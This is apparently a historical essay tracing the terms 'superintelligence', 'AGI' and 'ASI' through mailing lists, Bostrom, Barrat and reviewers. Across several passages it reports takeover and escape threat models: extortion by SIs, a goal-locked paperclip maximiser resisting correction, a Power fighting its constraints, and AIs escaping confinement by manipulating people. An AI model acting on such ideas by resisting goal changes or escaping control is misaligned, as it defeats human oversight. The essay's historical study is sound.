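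Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity: Horizon*, replied that corporations might count as enhancements, but that "superintelligence" should be kept for "something a LOT greater than human" because he thought this connotation was useful. His main reason for keeping corporations separate was speed. He argued that even a superintelligence no smarter than an ordinary corporation would change everything if it ran a thousand times as fast, because it could make a year's technological progress every few hours.

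Five years later, Bostrom (2003) gave different reasons, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for denying that corporations or the scientific community were superintelligences. He wrote that their parts are not integrated enough to make up one "intellect" and that they are worse than single humans in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

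His second reason is the stronger one, because the definition requires a superintelligence to outperform people in practically every field. A company may design a better aircraft than any engineer could, but it would still fail that requirement. The first reason requires a standard for how closely the parts of a mind must work together, and Bostrom did not supply one. The 1997 definition had allowed a superintelligence to run on many connected computers, so being spread out could not by itself disqualify something.

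### Yudkowsky's vocabulary

In the same years, Yudkowsky built up a set of terms for what such a mind would be, how it would begin and how it would treat people. His early favourite was "Power", a name from Vinge's fiction. *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human* (Yudkowsky, 1996) used it in December 1996 for an intelligence with "the mind of a god". *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998) noted that, of the Vinge stories he was discussing, only the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* contained "Powers of pure AI". In *Singularity Analysis*, he speculated that a Power might be able to write a program that could bring about the Singularity on a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer.

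"Transhuman AI" was a broader term for AI above the human level. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, September 1998) announced a long, half-finished document on how to build one. Its alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". The starting point was a seed AI, which could improve its own program, then use its greater intelligence to improve the program again. It did not have to start out superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a person.

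Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned the common assumption that it would lead immediately to "drastically superintelligent thinkers". Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis*, calling this the best objection anyone had raised. He argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second.

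Yudkowsky then described when self-improvement would continue and when it would stall. A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, and more efficient code makes the AI more intelligent. Suppose the first improvement adds ten points of intelligence and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20, so the AI hits a bottleneck. If each round adds at least as much as the last, self-improvement continues. He called the point where this starts the "Transcend Point".

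He admitted that he did not know where the bottlenecks were. He conceded that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds in general tend to get stuck at about that level. But he argued that people cannot rewire their own brains, so the human case is weak evidence about a mind that can. He guessed that intelligence would hit a bottleneck somewhere below the human level, then jump suddenly past the human level.

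On 24 December 2001, when list members were collecting definitions, Yudkowsky (2001) credited himself in *Re: Transhumanist Definitions* with "seed AI", dated 1998, 2000 and 2001, and "Friendly AI", dated 2000. The September 1998 announcement confirms that he was using "seed AI" by then. He also wrote that Mark Plus had defined a "Singularitarian" in 1991 as someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity, and that he himself had redefined the word in 2000 to mean someone who works to bring one about.

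His entry for "hard takeoff" has no name or date. He defined it as a Singularity that happens over hours or weeks rather than months or decades, most likely through an AI that rewrites its own code and takes over large amounts of computing power. Vinge had already contrasted "hard" and "soft" takeoffs in the September 1998 debate, and had rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome, so Yudkowsky was giving a definition with a timescale to a phrase at least three years old. He posted nine entries, but none was for "superintelligence". He used "superintelligent" in his entry for seed AI, apparently assuming readers already knew what it meant.

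Yudkowsky's glossary describes a Friendly AI as, "broadly speaking, one of the good guys". Yudkowsky (2001) gave a more careful account in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001. He used the term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He did not mean that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship. The term described the AI's behavior without specifying its internal design or level of intelligence. His examples ranged from an AI that controls a city's traffic to a superintelligence that manages all the matter in a solar system.

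### When the word became attached to danger

The 1981 news item on "creating superintelligence" had already mentioned a threat to the human species. Posts on the Extropians list linked superintelligence to danger from the earliest known record of "SI". On 26 August 1996, More warned that SIs living in computer networks could acquire "massive extortionary power", and he urged researchers to pay attention to the values they built in.

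Four days later, in *Re: Thinking about the future*, Clemmensen (1996) wrote that an SI could be dangerous without being hostile. An SI that wanted to think faster might turn all the mass in the solar system, including the sun, into computing equipment, destroying humanity as a "trivial side effect". On 31 August he added that an SI with some other goal would probably also seek more intelligence, because more intelligence makes most goals easier to reach. Later AI-risk writers emphasized this argument.

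Bostrom took part in the exchange, but wrote ">AI" instead of "SI". In a message that Clemmensen quoted on 3 September, Bostrom argued that a single malicious ">AI" could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Clemmensen thought it would need only weeks, and extended the point to any SI that could rapidly improve itself. Hanson (1996) disputed this extension in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*. He argued that people, companies and nations can all change themselves quickly, but that useful rapid change is much harder, and he saw no plausible argument that it would be easier for an SI.

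Yudkowsky instead feared attempts to constrain a Power. When a list member suggested in December 1996 that designers might permanently fix certain values in a new Power, he replied in capitals that this line of thought was the greatest known danger to humanity. He expected the Power to fight any rule people imposed on it, win, and perhaps then turn on them. A month earlier he had announced an essay that urged readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*). By 2001 he was writing at length about how to design an AI's goals, although he still advised designers to assume that they could not forcibly constrain it.

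Bostrom did not include danger in his definition, and at first he mostly discussed the two subjects separately. In the December 1997 paper he mentioned threats to the survival of the species only when discussing whether politicians might stop the research, where he wrote of the dangers that "superior artilects might pose". In the 1998 FAQ draft he asked how people could make the arrival of "superintelligences" more likely to benefit humans than to harm them. He said this might be the most important task the human species would ever face.

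The danger became a main subject in the 2003 paper. Bostrom repeated the definition with a stronger verb, "vastly outperforms", and explained that Deep Blue did not qualify because it played only chess and was not vastly better at it than the best humans. The strongest chess programs are now vastly better than the best humans, but they are still good only at chess. Bostrom accepted that "domain-specific" superintelligences might exist and said that his own subject was "general superintelligence". The table shows how his wording had changed since 1996.

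| Text | Margin required | Compared with | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| List post, September 1996 | "very much more intelligent" | Humans and existing groups of humans | Not stated |
| *Predictions from Philosophy?*, 1997, revised to 1998 | "drastically outperforms" | The best present-day humans | Every way |
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, December 1997 | "much smarter" | The best human brains | Practically every field |
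| FAQ draft, August 1998 | "greatly outperforms" | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003 | "vastly outperforms" | The best human brains | Practically every field |

In his argument about risk, Bostrom wrote that a specialised superintelligence might be only a tool, but a general one could make its own plans and need not have human motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist anyone who tried to change that goal. If a well-meaning team made a mistake in designing its goals, it might turn first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar story in 2001, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process.

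Bostrom's remedy also came partly from Yudkowsky. Bostrom wrote that the top goal of a superintelligence should be "friendliness", and cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the idea. He thought that a system that began with this goal would keep it, because switching to another goal would make the system less likely to benefit people. The argument assumes that the system has one clearly identified top goal. Bostrom acknowledged that humans may not have one, and he recommended building a superintelligence to have one.

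Bostrom still supported building superintelligence. It could cure diseases and help prevent other catastrophes, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology, so he judged that the overall risk would be lowest if people developed it "with great care, as soon as possible". *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reached a new audience in 2009, when the philosopher Susan Schneider included it in the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy: From Time Travel to Superintelligence*.

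## How artificial superintelligence became ASI

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, is the earliest known text to shorten "artificial superintelligence" to ASI. The full phrase was in print by April of that year, and AI researchers had been using the similar abbreviation AGI for about ten years, so Barrat may not have coined ASI.

### Why writers needed "artificial"

Bostrom's definition covered minds of any origin, and his 1998 FAQ draft gave "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry" as one example. Writers who accepted his definition but wanted to discuss only machines had to add a word such as "artificial".

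Members of the Extropians list cared about the difference because they disagreed about which kind of superintelligence would arrive first and which kind to hope for. In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to bring about the Singularity. He argued that human enhancement is a slow, two-stage cycle in which people invent a technology that makes them smarter, then use their extra intelligence to improve it. An AI that rewrites its own program needs only one stage. He added that the neurosurgical methods he had written about would take years and would have to begin in infancy to be fully effective.

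In March 1999 two members argued about the same choice in a thread called *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. They used "Powers", the list's word for godlike minds, and had to specify whether they meant "AI Powers" or human ones. One thought that a person could not become the first Power without extremely advanced nanotechnology, which he apparently expected around 2040, or 2025 at the earliest. He doubted that AI Powers would be any more hostile than human ones. The other answered that any Power except oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity "until he can transcend himself". Both expected some kind of superintelligence, so that word alone would not have distinguished the outcomes they were arguing about.

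By 2001 some members were treating AI as the only route. On 31 July J. R. Molloy wrote that Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as the moment "when AI exceeds intelligence of smartest humans". Michael Butler objected that a superintelligence "does not have to be 'an AI'" (Butler 2001, *Re: What is the singularity?*). He believed that Yudkowsky agreed, and that this was one of the main reasons Yudkowsky was trying to reach superintelligence first with an AI.

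The broad meaning lasted beyond the mailing lists. In January 2013, Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* still defined its subject as the emergence of superintelligence "through technological means". Following Vernor Vinge, the article counted AI as only one of several possible causes, so "artificial superintelligence" would have been too narrow.

The clearest use of the qualifier is in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor, Søraker and colleagues (2012). Its first part is called "A Singularity of Artificial Superintelligence" and its second "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence". The third, "A Singularity of Posthuman Superintelligence", deals with people who go beyond human limits. The table of contents on the editor Eric Steinhart's website, where the book appears as *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists nine main chapters in the first two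 parts. None has "artificial superintelligence" in its title, although two have "artificial general intelligence", so the editors probably chose the phrase in the headings themselves.

Their third part includes David Pearce's chapter on a "biointelligence explosion" and Randal Koene's on whole brain emulation, which means copying a person's brain into software. An emulation runs on a computer, but the editors grouped it with posthumans because it begins as a person. They evidently used "artificial" to describe where a mind came from rather than what it was made of. But if an ASI is any superintelligence that is a machine or a software system, a sufficiently capable emulation would be one too.

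Dictionary makers have not resolved this. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) listed "artificial superintelligence" in March 2025 and defined it as "a type of artificial intelligence" much more intelligent than any human. Whether an emulated person is a type of AI is debatable, but the example printed under the definition, from the technology site TechTarget, describes ASI as a "software-based system", which an emulation certainly is. Cambridge's definition also requires an artificial superintelligence to think, act and learn independently. Bostrom's did not, so a brilliant system that acted only on instructions could meet his definition but not Cambridge's.

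### Where AGI came from

Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Their provisional title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would be too controversial, because it implied that other researchers' AI was not real, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he "didn't love it tremendously" but soon concluded it was better than the alternatives.

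Goertzel wrote this account years later, but an email from the time supports its rough date. On 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky replied to a critic of the Singularity Institute's work on Friendly AI and sent the message to two mailing lists, SL4 and one named "agi" (Yudkowsky 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The second list's name shows that the abbreviation was in use before the book appeared, which Goertzel dates to 2005 and scholars who cite its chapters usually date to 2007.

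Legg was not the first to use the phrase. A few years after he suggested it, someone told Goertzel that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Gubrud worked near Goertzel, but the two had never met, and nothing in Goertzel's account suggests that Legg had read the article. On this evidence, Gubrud was the first known to use the phrase, Legg came up with it independently, and Goertzel popularised it. Goertzel claims only that he spread the term and "did sort of commission its creation".

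Goertzel and Pennachin could have used "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. First, its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built successful specialised systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel and Pennachin found that pairing awkward. Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, from John Searle's discussion of whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, a question that could remain open even if a machine matched people at every task.

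"AGI" had the advantage of looking like "AI" with a letter added. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He still found fault with all three words:

- "Artificial" suggested a tool, which was not all he had in mind.
- "General" promised too much, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.
- "Intelligence" had no agreed meaning, and Legg and a co-author had collected more than seventy definitions of it.

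Goertzel responded to the problem with "general" by distinguishing how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is. The later series ANI, AGI and ASI mixes the two, since "narrow" and "general" describe the range of things a system can do, whereas "super" describes how well it does them. The name "ASI" therefore doesn't indicate that the system must be good at nearly everything, and a reader has to learn that from a definition such as Bostrom's.

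People also had less need for the term ASI while AGI kept its original, broader meaning. Goertzel and Pennachin's book was about machines at the human level "and beyond", so a machine vastly more intelligent than people was a very capable AGI. A separate term became more useful as people began to use AGI for roughly human-level ability. That change was still incomplete in 2015, when Tim Urban explained the three terms on Wait But Why. He defined AGI as AI "at least as intellectually capable as a human", which, read literally, includes every ASI.

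### Rival labels, 2008 to 2012

Before "ASI" caught on, people who wanted to specify a machine often wrote "machine superintelligence". In his 2012 timeline, Muehlhauser called one stage of development "artificial general intelligence" and the next "machine superintelligence", rather than "artificial superintelligence".

Legg used the same label, written as three words, in the title of his 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", which also proposed a formal measure of intelligence. He gave a talk with the same title to about fifty people in London on 31 October 2009, hosted by UKH+, a British transhumanist group. Wood (2009) summarised the talk's final slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed on that slide that desktop computers in the early 2020s would run at a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful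 algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks, a type of neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and that the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times as fast as desktop machines. An AGI that was almost at the human level on a desktop might suddenly become a machine super intelligence when its makers moved it to a supercomputer. He expected no practical theory of Friendly AI to exist by then. The two stages in this scenario match the later AGI and ASI, but Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" seven years earlier, called the higher stage "machine" rather than "artificial" super intelligence.

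At the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009, according to Wood, the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for anything greater and "AI++" for intelligence much greater than human. The plus sign worked roughly like the ">" that Extropians had put in front of "AI" in the 1990s, but Chalmers could add a second one to mark a further level.

Chalmers needed the extra step to examine I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He asked which methods of building AI could be extended to produce ever more intelligent machines. Brain emulation might produce AI, but he called it "not extendible" because copying a human brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent than the original. He considered direct programming "really hard" and machine learning "still hard". He favored simulated evolution, since evolution had already produced human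 intelligence and might go further in a faster, better-designed environment. He suggested running it in a sealed virtual world and keeping out information about our own, so that the minds that evolved there could not learn how to manipulate people and escape.

These labels can describe a possibility that the terms "AGI" and "ASI" tend to obscure. Research might reach AI+ and stall there, leaving machines somewhat more intelligent than the best human but nowhere near AI++. Such machines would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but they would also fit poorly under AGI in its usual sense. A writer with only "AGI" and "ASI" would have to use one of them anyway.

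Chalmers's terms were probably too much like algebra for general use. "AI++" is awkward to say aloud, and a reader who has not seen the definitions cannot tell how much more intelligence a plus sign stands for. "Machine superintelligence" is easy to understand, but its initials, MSI, don't resemble AI or AGI. "Artificial superintelligence" has the same first and last initials as both. This may be why people shortened that phrase instead, though no writer of the time is known to have given that reason.

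### The earliest known uses

The earliest firmly dated use of "artificial superintelligence" found so far is in *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, an article on io9, a website about science and science fiction. The article describes the Singularity as the arrival of either "greater-than-human artificial general intelligence (or artificial superintelligence)" or human-like AGI. It uses "artificial superintelligence" as another name for AGI above the human level. This is a lower standard than Bostrom's, because "greater-than-human" would include Chalmers's AI+.

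The article was online by 1 April 2013, when Daveski17 (2013), in *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, quoted its opening paragraph on a computer-security forum. Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses* as an ebook two days later and in hardback on 13 April. The book's copyright date is 2012, and the publisher's page for it includes two endorsements from March 2013, so the editors had almost certainly written their headings before the io9 article appeared. Neither the io9 writer nor the editors presented the phrase as new. The io9 writer used it to explain something else, and the editors used it in headings, which have no room for an explanation. All of them seem to have expected readers to understand it, which suggests the phrase was older than 2012 or its meaning was obvious from its parts.

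In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat spelled out "artificial superintelligence", introduced the abbreviation "ASI" and then used it as an ordinary noun. In an extract on the science-fiction site Reactor, he asks readers to put themselves "in the ASI's shoes" and imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. Here "ASI" refers to a particular machine, as "an AI" can. Cambridge Dictionary, by contrast, marks the full phrase as uncountable, so there it names a kind of technology.

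Soon afterwards George Dvorsky of io9 used the abbreviation in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The interview, *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?*, has no visible date, but Dvorsky refers to *Her*, released in December 2013, as its director's latest film, and Muehlhauser mentions Bostrom's 2014 book as forthcoming. Dvorsky writes "artificial superintelligence (ASI)" in his first question and "ASI" in three later ones. In another he writes "SAI", which suggests that he had not settled on one abbreviation. He doesn't explain "SAI", but it may have stood for "superintelligent" or "superhuman" artificial intelligence.

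Muehlhauser used neither in his answers. He spoke of "machine superintelligence", as he had in 2012, and of the "superintelligence control problem". He also said that fewer than five people in the world were working on the subject full-time when he first looked into it, a few months after mid-2010. If the head of MIRI was not using ASI in early 2014, the abbreviation was probably not yet standard among the few specialists, although one interview is weak evidence.

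| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 April 2013 | io9 on AI catastrophe | "artificial superintelligence" |
| 3 April 2013, copyright 2012 | *Singularity Hypotheses* | "Artificial Superintelligence" in two headings |
| October 2013 | Barrat's *Our Final Invention* | "artificial superintelligence" and "ASI" |
| December 2013 to mid-2014 | io9 interview with Muehlhauser | "ASI" and "SAI" |
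| January 2015 | Wait But Why | "ASI", after "ANI" and "AGI" |

### Who coined ASI

Barrat's text is the earliest found that contains the abbreviation, but he may not have invented it. He spells out the phrase and then gives its initials, as a writer might when introducing an abbreviation of his own. But he was a documentary filmmaker writing for the general public, so he would have had to explain the abbreviation even if specialists already used it.

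Dvorsky is a less likely source. His site published the full phrase six months before Barrat's book came out, but his earliest known use of "ASI" is later than Barrat's. He may have taken it from Barrat. The introduction to the Muehlhauser interview links to io9's extract from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, so Dvorsky knew of the extract, but he may not have learned the abbreviation there. Urban published his explainer more than a year after Barrat's book, so he did not coin the term, even if many readers first met it on his blog.

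People may credit Bostrom with coining "ASI" because many now attach his definition of superintelligence to it, but no known text shows that he introduced the abbreviation. Nerlich found a June 2024 item in the Economic Times about artificial superintelligence that repeated Bostrom's 1997 wording without attribution. That wording defined superintelligence in general, and in the 1990s Bostrom abbreviated machine superintelligence as ">AI".

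It is quite possible that several people coined ASI independently. Anyone who knew "AGI" could replace the G with an S, a step that the io9 article's definition makes almost obvious. People who used SI, the old mailing-list abbreviation for "superintelligence", also had a good reason to put an A in front of it, because SI was ambiguous. It had also stood for "synthetic intelligence", and one member of the Extropians list had to explain to Yudkowsky that he had not meant the Singularity by it. Gubrud and Legg apparently came up with "artificial general intelligence" separately, and that phrase was harder to predict than ASI was by 2013.

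For the same reason, an earlier example probably exists. By about 2003, AGI was in use and SI was several years old, so someone could have written ASI in the decade before Barrat did. The most promising places to look are the archives of SL4 and of extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list, along with Dvorsky's personal blog and digitised books. Wikipedia's edit histories would give the most exact date, because the site records the time of every change.

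## What Our Final Invention and Superintelligence did to the vocabulary

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published on 1 October 2013, presented the abbreviation "ASI" to general readers as the name for the stage after AGI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in Britain on 3 July 2014, gave a new definition of superintelligence and divided it into three forms. Bostrom kept the older word, and no known passage of his book contains "ASI".

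### Barrat's opening chapter

Barrat begins with a story about an AI that rewrites its own program on a supercomputer. In the extract on Reactor, the AI passes "the intelligence level of a human, known as AGI", and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. Barrat writes that people are for the first time in the presence of an intelligence greater than their own, which he calls "Artificial superintelligence, or ASI."

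It is unclear when in Barrat's story the machine becomes an ASI. A thousandfold lead in intelligence should meet any definition, but "greater than their own" would also describe a machine slightly smarter than humans. Later in the chapter, Barrat adopts the lower standard by applying the phrase to any AI "that is smarter than humans". Bostrom's 1997 definition had required an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains.

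The thousandfold figure is also hard to interpret. It treats intelligence as an amount, but Barrat's AI checks its progress with IQ tests, and an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. The figure does fit Barrat's other numbers. His AI gains 3 per cent with each rewrite, so with compounding it would need about 234 rewrites to multiply its intelligence by a thousand. That is roughly one every twelve minutes for two days, which agrees with his statement that each rewrite takes "just minutes".

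After introducing the abbreviation, Barrat uses it more than fifty times before the story ends. He uses it both like the name of a kind of creature ("an ASI", "a thousand war-gaming ASIs") and like the name of a technology ("creating ASI"). He also puts it before other nouns, as in "ASI nonproliferation treaty". The full phrase would have been clumsy in most of these places, so he had a practical reason to shorten it.

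Barrat then mostly stops using the abbreviation "ASI". In the rest of the chapter, where he argues in his own voice, he writes "superintelligent AI", "machine-based superintelligence" and "artificial superintelligences". He also quotes Bostrom on "superintelligence" without adding "artificial". In the later chapter that io9 excerpted, he uses "ASI" once and spells it out again.

That single use is about I. J. Good, who had written that people could probably build a machine with "ultraintelligence" for double the cost of a human-level one. Barrat paraphrases this as "for a few dollars more you can get ASI". He notes that Good never used the term "singularity" but gives no such warning about "ASI", so a reader could easily take it for Good's own term. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good still wrote of the "ultra-intelligent machine", although by then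 he suspected that it would lead to humanity's extinction rather than its survival.

"ASI" and "ultraintelligent machine" also belong to different stages of the argument. Good started with an ultraintelligent machine, which would set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines. In Barrat's story, the explosion is already under way when the AI reaches the human level, and it produces an ASI. He therefore calls AGI "the bridge to ASI".

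Barrat writes that human-level AI is "commonly called AGI" and that AI above that level is "often called artificial superintelligence". This is fairly good evidence that he had met the full phrase elsewhere, but weaker evidence that he had met the abbreviation "ASI", since he applies "often called" only to the phrase.

### Which reviewers used "ASI"

Three early reviewers are known to have adopted the abbreviation "ASI". Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), a blog review, defines both abbreviations and describes an ASI as a machine more intelligent than "the most intelligent human". This standard is stricter than Barrat's, though it still doesn't require a wide margin.

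Ronald Bailey used "ASI" in *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, his review of *Our Final Invention* for Reason. The review must have appeared by 13 January 2014, when a blogger wrote in a Quicksilber post, also titled *Our Final Invention*, that they had read it before the book. The blogger used "AGI" and "ASI" throughout the post. They had therefore seen "ASI" in Bailey's review first, although they would have learned it from the book anyway.

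The three reviewers spelled the full phrase three ways, as "Artificial Super Intelligence", "artificial super-intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence". All of them shorten to ASI, so the abbreviation was more stable than the full phrase.

Bailey also wrote that he had "long been aware of the ongoing discussions about the dangers of ASI". He probably meant that he knew the subject. The sentence does not show that he had known the abbreviation for long.

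Other reviewers did not use "ASI". Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, reviewed the book in *Scientific American* on 11 October 2013. He explained "what researchers call" ANI and AGI, but called greater-than-human intelligence "superintelligence". Barrat's first chapter uses "AGI" and "ASI" but not "ANI". Baum was closer to the field than most reviewers. He had surveyed AGI researchers in 2009, Barrat had cited his work, and he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If "ASI" had been the usual term among specialists, he would probably have explained it too.

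The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about Barrat's book for the New Yorker on 24 October, and the Oxford Martin School reprinted the piece. He discussed "super-intelligent computers" but used neither AGI nor ASI. Miller (2013) wrote of "runaway" AI in the Washington Post column *Artificial intelligence*. *Man vs. Machine*, by James C. Banks in the Washington Examiner, contains "superintelligence" only in a quotation from Barrat.

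| Date | Reviewer | Words for AI above the human level |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2013 | Scientific American | "superintelligence", "superintelligent AGI" |
| 24 October 2013 | Marcus, reprinted by the Oxford Martin School | "super-intelligent computers" |
| 16 December 2013 | Fourmilab | "Artificial Super Intelligence", "ASI" |
| 18 December 2013 | Miller | "runaway" AI |
| By 13 January 2014 | Reason | "artificial super-intelligence", "ASI" |
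| 13 January 2014 | Quicksilber | "artificial superintelligence", "ASI" |
| 13 February 2014 | Peter | "superintelligent", "superhuman" |
| Undated | Washington Examiner | "machine-based superintelligence", quoting Barrat |

Of the eight reviews, the two with the largest general readerships, in the New Yorker and the Washington Post, used neither abbreviation, though eight reviews are too few to establish a firm pattern.

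Peter (2014), in *Our Final Invention*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, often used "AGI" but never used "ASI". He wrote of an AGI that "might become superintelligent", which makes superintelligence a condition that an AGI reaches, whereas Barrat calls the machine "ASI" once it reaches that condition. A later post on the same blog is titled "Beating China to ASI", so Peter eventually adopted the abbreviation, but nothing in the review indicates that he learned it from Barrat.

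Peter thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours. He said many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and he asked why Barrat had not considered an AGI that takes years to become superhuman. Fourmilab accepted that the change might happen "in an eyeblink", while Quicksilber thought it might or might not be quick. The speed affects which terms people need. They would hardly need a word for the machines in between if the change took two days, but over ten years they would live with systems that are clearly better than people at many things and fit neither label well.

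### What Barrat later said about the terms

While promoting the book in an interview with Smithsonian magazine, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat spoke of "A.G.I.", "super-intelligence" and "super-intelligent machines", but never of ASI. The narrower term would have been wrong at one point, where he described a hope he associated with Ray Kurzweil, that people would enhance their brains with computer implants and super-intelligence would therefore be "at least partly human". Barrat doubted that this would make it safe, because people have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack.

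His publisher also avoided "ASI". The description on Macmillan's page for the paperback of *Our Final Invention* refers to "human-level intelligence" and to "beings whose intelligence dwarfs our own". "ASI" appears on the page only in a quotation from Bailey's review, without explanation.

Quercus published a new edition of *Our Final Invention* on 20 July 2023, according to London Review Bookshop's page for the book. In an added preface about the decade since the first edition, Barrat criticised companies for releasing systems based on large language models and said he was frightened. He is not known to have said where he found "ASI" or to have claimed it as his own.

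By 2025 Barrat was treating "ASI" as an established name. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, a summary of his book of that year, he wrote that a runaway process of self-improvement could lead to "artificial superintelligence, also known as ASI". He defined AGI as an AI that can perform nearly any human task in any field. He credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and Bostrom with the thought experiment about paperclips, but named no source for ASI. He still switched between "ASI", "superintelligent AI" and "superintelligence". Publishers Weekly's *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short review of the same book, also switches from "an artificial superintelligence" to "a superintelligence" in consecutive sentences.

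### Bostrom's 2014 definition

Bostrom's book tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Erler and Müller (2025) quote this definition and Bostrom's comments on it in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to improve human thinking. Bostrom called the definition "noncommittal" about how anyone might build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious. Both points had been in his 1998 draft, but the wording of the definition differs from that of 1997 in almost every phrase.

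| Part of the definition | 1997 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | "much smarter" | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance" |
| Compared with | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| Range | "practically every field" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Examples | Scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | None |

The change from "the best human brains" to "humans" matters most. Suppose a machine translates novels far better than an ordinary bilingual person but only as well as the finest literary translators. Under the 1997 definition, it falls short in translation. Under the 2014 definition, it falls short only if "humans" means all people rather than typical people, and the wording allows either reading. Bostrom probably did not intend to lower the standard, because much of his book is about a machine that could take control of the world from humanity, and a system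 that merely outdid the average person would be unlikely to do that.

The margin is as vague as before, but "cognitive performance" puts the emphasis on results. Two systems' performance at proving theorems can be compared without deciding whether either is "smart". The 1998 draft had already emphasized results with "greatly outperforms". The adjective "cognitive" also excludes strength and dexterity.

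"Practically every field" and "virtually all domains" mean nearly the same thing. Adding "of interest" allows a superintelligence to be bad at things nobody cares about, though Bostrom does not specify whose interest counts. A machine that cannot judge perfume might qualify as superintelligent to a physicist but not to a perfumer. Dropping the three examples also makes the range harder to judge, since "social skills" had made it obvious that Bostrom was thinking of more than mathematics and science.

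As in 2003, Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences. Erler and Müller's example is AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi better than any person. It is broader than the chess computer Deep Blue but can do nothing outside those games. They also discuss a proposal for an AI adviser that knows more about morality than any human expert. If it worked, it would be superintelligent about ethics without being an AGI, though they take superintelligence in the full sense to entail a form of AGI.

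Bostrom's definition covers minds of every kind, and in his second chapter he discusses brain emulation, biological improvement, brain-computer interfaces and networks of people as well as AI. But he thought machines had much more room to improve. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group in October 2014, *Superintelligence 5*, list the advantages he described. The components of a digital mind could run ten million times as fast as neurons and exchange signals about two million times as fast. People could also copy such a mind, edit it easily and give it far more components than fit in a skull.

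Most of Bostrom's book is about machines, so a reader could easily come to think of "superintelligence" as a word for machines, even though he defines it more broadly. He had little need for the word "artificial". Where the cover text needs to specify machines, it uses "machine superintelligence", the label that Muehlhauser and Shane Legg had preferred. The abbreviation ASI does not appear in the cover text, the chapter titles, the definition or the accounts of the three forms. If Bostrom had relied on it, he would probably have used it in at least one of those places.

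### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

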